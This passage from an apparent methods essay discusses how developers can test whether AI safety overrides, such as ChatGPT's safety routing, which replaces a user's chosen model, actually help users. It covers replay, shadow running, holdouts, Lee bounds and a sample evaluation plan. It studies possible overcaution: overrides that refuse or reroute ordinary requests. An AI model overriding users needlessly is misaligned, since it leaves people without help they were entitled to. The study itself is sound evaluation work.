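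*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI used replay to forecast how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after a model's release. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the model under test write the next reply. When a rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For GPT‑5.4, the researchers froze their forecasts before looking at the real figures, and the method did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change.

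The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21, mostly because the test environment differed technically from the live one. Differences in the conversations, where user adaptation would appear, would have caused an error of at most about a factor of 2.5. That is encouraging for replay, but the forecasts were for successive versions of similar models, not for a new override policy that gave people a reason to change what they asked.

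Williams and colleagues acknowledge that replaying one reply may miss how users and models adapt to each other over several messages, although simulating more messages didn't noticeably improve their estimates. They also had to exclude Temporary Chats and people who hadn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Someone who wants to hide a problem may well choose one of those settings.

Replay requires computing time and grading, but no one is exposed to the new policy. Because it measures replies, it can't show whether anyone is better off.

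### Running the policy in the shadows

In shadow running, the new policy records what it would have done with live requests while the old policy still decides what users see. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places this step after offline tests and simulations, and before release to a small group of users.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a system that monitors an AI agent. One rule flagged repetitive text as a sign of fabrication. On its first day in shadow mode, it misfired on a star-rating field that about ten sources shared. In live use, this false alarm would have returned every day. The team fixed it the same day, and the monitor then raised no alarms during the planned 26-day test. The lack of alarms is good evidence that the monitor had stopped misfiring, but not that it would catch a real fabrication.

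Users don't see a shadow override, so they can't adapt to it. Running ChatGPT's safety routing in shadow first could have shown that Dungeons & Dragons battles triggered it, without annoying any players. But a shadow run couldn't have shown how users would respond to being rerouted, and it would have missed subjects they had already stopped raising because of earlier policies.

Shadow running becomes more useful inside an experiment. The developer runs the detector in both groups but acts on it only in the policy group, then compares the people the policy overrode with the people in the other group it would have overridden. Suppose the policy affects 1% of users and raises the share of them who fare well by 10 percentage points. The average gain across all users is only 0.1 percentage points. If outcomes vary about as much among flagged people as among all users, comparing only the flagged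 people requires about a hundredth as many users in total.

To compare users with and without the override policy, the developer must select people in both groups by the first message that triggers the detector. After the first override, people in the policy group may reword their requests or avoid the subject, so later flags may no longer identify similar people in the two groups.

An operator doesn't need to create a new holdout group if a model's refusals vary by chance, as in Kireyev's study. This method covers only the next message, and it requires a record of which replies were refusals, a numerical summary of each prompt's content, a moderation score and an outcome for the user.

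### Long holdouts and a period of equal treatment

A holdout group can last for years. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes how researchers used Facebook's existing holdout group in a nine-year experiment on whether advertising makes users better or worse off. They needed a long experiment because users can take a while to adjust. Companies keep such groups to measure the combined effect of many product changes, but researchers can also use them to study welfare by asking members how they fare.

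A long holdout gives users time to learn, but the gap between the groups combines the policy's current effect with the effect of what users have learned from it. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google separates the two. In a "post-period" after the experiment, both groups get the same treatment, so any remaining difference must come from the earlier months.

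Suppose 1,000 people have been on an override policy for three months and a holdout group of 1,000 has not, and the developer then ends the policy. Over the next month, 120 people from the holdout group ask about medication, but only 90 from the policy group do. The difference of 30 reflects the earlier policy. Some people may have learned to ask a pharmacist, while others may have given up or left the service. Comparing the groups after the policy ends therefore shows that it had a lasting effect, but not whether that effect is good.

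Hohnhold and colleagues found it basically impossible to isolate users' learning with a statistical model while the two groups were still receiving different treatments. Seasons and other updates kept changing the treatment's immediate effect, often by more than learning did. Microsoft's difference-in-differences method could mistake such changes for learning, because it counts any later change in the effect as learning. ChatGPT's models change often enough to cause the same problem.

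This design gives a result only after the experiment ends. Google solves this by adding a second treatment group whose members are chosen afresh each day. On a given day, these people see the same thing as the long-term treatment group, but they formed their habits without it, so the difference between the two groups measures learning as it happens. If each person had a 1% chance of being chosen on any day, they would spend about one day in the group over three months.

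Google used this method to measure how people's willingness to click on search advertisements changed after ten changes to the system. In each case, their willingness moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the conference paper on this work, attributes these shifts to the quality of the advertisements people had already seen or clicked. Partly as a result, Google cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years and reported that both users and the business benefited. A short test of revenue would have favoured more advertisements.

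Daily switching would be harder to hide with an override policy. A man might notice that the assistant overrode him about his grief on Tuesday but discussed it freely on Wednesday, and conclude that it was unreliable. Google's studies also usually took about three months of treatment. Data from a post-period cover only people who still use the service, which matters more for overrides because the policy itself may drive people away.

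Developers have tools for randomised tests. A forum post, *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, reports that OpenAI bought the testing company Statsig and tracks hourly user retention to find faults in its coding assistant, Codex. Retention may help find a broken feature, but evaluating a paternalistic policy requires an outcome that shows whether people benefited. OpenAI's October 2025 account of its safety changes gave no results from a holdout group. Williams and colleagues checked their forecasts against live traffic after each release, which tests the forecasts but not whether users benefited.

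### Assigning communities and new users

If people share workarounds or warn each other about a policy, a developer can assign whole communities, such as schools or workplaces, to each version of the policy instead of assigning individuals. Users then mostly talk to others under the same version, and the developer can see how norms change when a whole community is under it. This design accounts for spillover within communities, but not for spillover between them, such as when someone posts a guide publicly online.

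The cost is precision, because people in the same community tend to resemble each other. If $n$ people belong to communities of $m$ people each, and $\rho$ measures how alike people in a community are, the experiment is only as informative as one with this many independent people:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 100 schools of 200 pupils and an intraclass correlation of $\rho = 0.02$, 20,000 pupils provide about as much statistical information as 4,000 independently sampled pupils. A developer with only a dozen communities may not be able to tell a real effect from the influence of one unusual community.

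Existing users bring habits they formed under earlier policies. A developer can avoid this problem by randomly assigning new users to different override policies when they first sign up, though people in both groups may already have heard what the assistant refuses to discuss. The results may not apply to people who have used the assistant for years.

A developer could also compare newcomers with long-standing users on the same policy. *Identifying Panel Conditioning with Refreshment Samples* (Okubo, 2026) examines a similar comparison in surveys that question the same people repeatedly. Taking part can change people's answers, and some people drop out. A fresh sample measures the population without that experience, but the difference between fresh and continuing participants still combines the effect of having taken part with the effect of who stayed.

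How much dropout matters depends on how many participants stay. If 80% stay and the answers follow a bell curve, then without further assumptions the average effect on those who stay could lie anywhere in a range 0.70 standard deviations wide. A common remedy is to compare continuing participants only with newcomers who later stay equally long. Okubo shows that this works only if the people who stay differ from the rest in the same way in both groups. That may not be true when an assistant has become known for refusing health questions, because some people who would have hated the refusals will never sign up.

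### How much could the leavers change the answer?

Suppose a developer randomly assigns 1,000 people to a holdout group and 1,000 to an override policy. Three months later, 900 of the holdout group are still using the assistant, and 60% of them say it serves them well. Under the policy, 800 remain, and 65% say the same. The policy seems to have raised that share by five percentage points.

*Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008) gives a way to calculate how far such a comparison could be wrong. The method assumes monotonicity, which here means that the policy may make people leave but never makes anyone stay who would otherwise have left. Under this assumption, all 800 people who stayed under the policy would also have stayed without it. The 900 in the holdout group include about 800 people of the same sort and about 100 who would have left under the policy.

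The developer doesn't know which 100 those are, so it considers the two extremes. In the holdout group, 540 people are well served. If all 100 are among them, the comparable figure is (540 − 100) / 800 = 55%, and the policy's effect is +10 points. If none are, the figure is 540 / 800 = 67.5%, and the effect is −2.5 points. The apparent five-point gain could therefore be a loss.

This range covers only people who would stay with or without the policy. It leaves out people the policy drove away, who may be the ones it hurt most. With groups this small, accounting for chance would also widen the range by several points at each end.

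Lee devised the method to study Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. Researchers could observe wages only for people who had jobs. Four years after assignment, 61% of those offered the programme and 57% of the control group had observable wages. Because more wages were missing from the control group, Lee trimmed the programme group by 6.8%. The estimated effect on wages then ranged from about −2% to +9%. Filling in every missing wage with an extreme value instead gave a range from −75% to +80%.

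Most of the narrowing of the range comes from assuming monotonicity, which Lee says is fundamentally untestable with this kind of data. Random assignment doesn't guarantee it either, so *Partial Identification under Stratified Randomization* (2026) notes that researchers have to justify it on empirical grounds. An override policy could easily violate it. A man who would have abandoned ChatGPT after a blunt answer about his diagnosis might stay because a more careful model answered him, while his sister might leave because she wanted the blunt answer.

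Semenova (2020) shows in *Better Lee Bounds* that the assumption fails in the Job Corps data. Her alternative requires it to hold only among people with the same characteristics at the start of the study. This would allow a policy to drive away long-standing users and retain new ones, as long as the developer had recorded who was new. The siblings would still violate the assumption if they had the same recorded characteristics.

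*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an effect of +0.77 on the score for one task, but the bounds run from −1.58 to +1.90, and the paper describes monotonicity as less clear-cut there. On another task, the bounds, −7.01 and −3.34, are both below zero, so the missing people couldn't have changed the conclusion that the intervention lowered scores among those who would have completed the task either way.

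The other experiment, *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), filled in the missing answers of people who dropped out with their earlier answers. This assumes that the intervention had no effect on those people, so the study also reports Lee bounds. The assumption would be especially risky for an override policy, because the policy might be the reason people quit.

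If the developer doesn't trust monotonicity, it can still calculate a range in the example above. At most 200 of the 900 people who stayed in the holdout group could have left under the policy, so at least 700 of every 1,000 would stay either way. Lee describes how to use this minimum to trim both groups. The developer can also calculate a range for all 1,000 people in each group by assuming first that everyone who left is well served, and then that none of them are.

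The surest way to narrow the range is to find the people who left and ask them. Suppose the developer reaches 80 of the 100 people who left the holdout group and learns that 40 are well served, then reaches 160 of the 200 who left under the policy and learns that 56 are. The holdout group then has between 580 and 600 well-served people, and the policy group has between 576 and 616.

| Evidence and assumption | People covered | Effect in percentage points |
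|---|---|---|
| Only stayers, with no correction | Stayers, who may differ between groups | +5 |
| Only stayers, with monotonicity | Those who would stay either way | −2.5 to +10 |
| Only stayers, without monotonicity | Those who would stay either way | −17 to +26 |
| No follow-up, all possible outcomes for leavers | Everyone | −12 to +18 |
| Follow-up of 80% of leavers | Everyone | −2.4 to +3.6 |

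Following up people who leave gives the narrowest range that covers everyone, and it needs no assumption about why they left. In this example, that range makes a large benefit look unlikely. To get such follow-up, researchers in the Job Corps evaluation planned interviews with 15,386 people at assignment and 12, 30 and 48 months later, whether or not they had taken part in the programme. By week 90, the shares of the two groups with complete earnings records differed by only 0.3 percentage points.

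A developer would have to ask users for contact details and permission at the start, before anyone has a reason to leave. It should also measure outcomes outside the service, because a user who has learned to hide distress from the assistant may hide it again when the assistant asks how she is feeling. She might be more open with an independent research group that never shares individual answers with the developer.

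Following up with people who left is intrusive, however. Some left because they no longer wanted the company to know about them. A text message that mentions a study of emotional conversations could reveal a secret if a husband or parent saw it. The researchers should use neutral wording, collect as little data as possible and let people withdraw at any time. Those who refuse will still be missing from the data, so the developer will also need bounds on how much their absence could change the results.

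### Withholding protection, and telling users about it

A holdout group raises an ethical problem because the developer thinks the override protects people. If the developer is right, some people in the holdout group will suffer harm that the override could have prevented. But the developer may be wrong, in which case people subject to the override will suffer instead, as some patients did in the warfarin trial described earlier. The case for a holdout is strongest when the developer doesn't know whether using the override or withholding it would do more harm.

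The Job Corps evaluation kept 5,977 eligible applicants out of the programme for three years. An AI developer rarely needs to withhold so much. It can keep crisis resources and protections against immediate danger in every group and randomise only the cases where experts disagree. Or it can compare two forms of override, such as switching models and offering to switch. However, neither experiment can show whether the protections that everyone received do more good than harm.

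Shadow running raises its own ethical problem. If the detector flags a man as suicidal and the developer only records the flag, the developer has identified a person in danger and done nothing to help him. Signs of immediate danger should therefore trigger help even in shadow mode.

Deciding whether to tell users about the policy is harder. Users who know what triggers an override may hide less, or they may learn exactly what to hide, and the music experiment doesn't show which will happen.

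If users can opt out, a developer can avoid self-selection by randomising the offer. Suppose 10,000 people get a policy with an off switch, and 2,000 turn it off. The developer should compare all 10,000 with the holdout group, not just the 8,000 who kept the policy. This comparison measures the effect of offering the policy, which the developer needs to know if it plans to offer it to everyone. Lee treats Job Corps the same way, since many people who could enrol didn't have to.

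A study could test whether disclosure helps by adding a group that is told about the override policy and can switch it off. In the outside interviews, researchers could ask people in every group whether they hold things back from the assistant. If fewer people hold things back in the disclosure group, disclosure has reduced concealment. If a similar share do but many switch the policy off, disclosure has mainly changed who is subject to it.

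### An evaluation plan for safety routing

ChatGPT's safety routing in September 2025 is a good test case because it covered much more than acute distress, as The Decoder noted. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) says that updates to the routing help ChatGPT calm conversations and direct people to real crisis resources.

The hypothetical plan below would test whether adults who write about emotional subjects, but show no signs of acute distress, are better off when the router replaces the model they chose. People in acute distress get the protective response in every group. The numbers are illustrative, and the developer would set and publish its own before collecting data.

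| Stage | What the developer does | Rule fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Replay, two weeks | Has clinicians and ordinary users compare both models' replies to old messages without knowing which model wrote them | Stop if they prefer the chosen model's reply in more than half of cases |
| Shadow running, four weeks | Reviews 1,000 random messages that the router would have rerouted | Fix the detector and repeat if more than 20% are plainly harmless |
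| Experiment, three months | Randomly assigns accounts to three groups | Pause if serious harm is clearly more common in one group |
| Equal treatment, four weeks | Gives all groups the version that seems safer so far | Report lasting differences in what people ask, whatever the main result |
| Outside interviews, at three and twelve months | Has an independent group interview stayers and leavers | Base the main decision on the three-month interviews |

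The first experimental group is routed but told about it only if they ask. The second gets a notice each time and can switch the routing off. The third is a holdout group, for which the detector runs but doesn't trigger routing. The developer puts accounts that share a device or payment card in the same group, to limit the use of second accounts. The main comparison is between the group with notices and the holdout group, and the analysis counts everyone in the group the developer assigned them to.

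The main outcome is the share of flagged people who say, three months after their first flag, that they got the help they needed with the problem they had written about. The interviewers also measure distress with a standard questionnaire and ask where people took the problem, whether they hide things from the assistant, and whether they approve of the routing now that they know about it. The developer also records ratings, complaints and retention, but doesn't use them to judge whether the policy serves users.

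If about half of the holdout group got the help they needed, the developer would need roughly 4,400 completed interviews in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points. If 70% of people agree to an interview, the detector would have to flag about 6,200 people in each group. If it flags 1% of accounts in three months, each group needs about 620,000 accounts. This is a lot for most developers, but feasible for a service as large as ChatGPT.

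An independent board checks each month for serious harm, such as suicide attempts, that researchers have confirmed outside the service. It pauses a version if cases are divided between the groups so unevenly that chance would produce such a split less than 1% of the time. With 18 cases in two groups of equal size, a split of 15 to 3 would trigger a pause, but 14 to 4 would not. If the holdout group is doing worse, the board can move its members to the routing. Because serious harm is rare, a study could miss a real increase without ever triggering this rule.

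At the end, the developer calculates bounds that account for the people it couldn't interview, then widens them to allow for chance. If 70% of one group and 68% of the other respond, the estimated gain has to be nearly four points before the whole range is above zero. A gain of three points might not be enough, so the developer should recruit more people than the basic calculation requires or work harder to reach those who don't respond.

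The developer keeps the routing as the default only if the whole range is above zero, and withdraws it for these conversations if the whole range is below zero. If the range includes zero, the developer lets users turn the routing on for themselves. This last rule is a value judgement, because it puts the burden of proof on the override, as Dworkin does with paternalistic laws. Someone who thinks a missed case is much worse than a needless override might choose a different rule, but should do so before seeing the results.

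The main comparison still misses anyone who heard about the routing and stopped writing about emotional subjects before the detector could flag them. So the interviewers also contact a random sample of all accounts in each group, flagged or not. If people in the group with routing are more likely to say they now keep emotional subjects from ChatGPT, the developer will have found an effect that it couldn't see in its logs.
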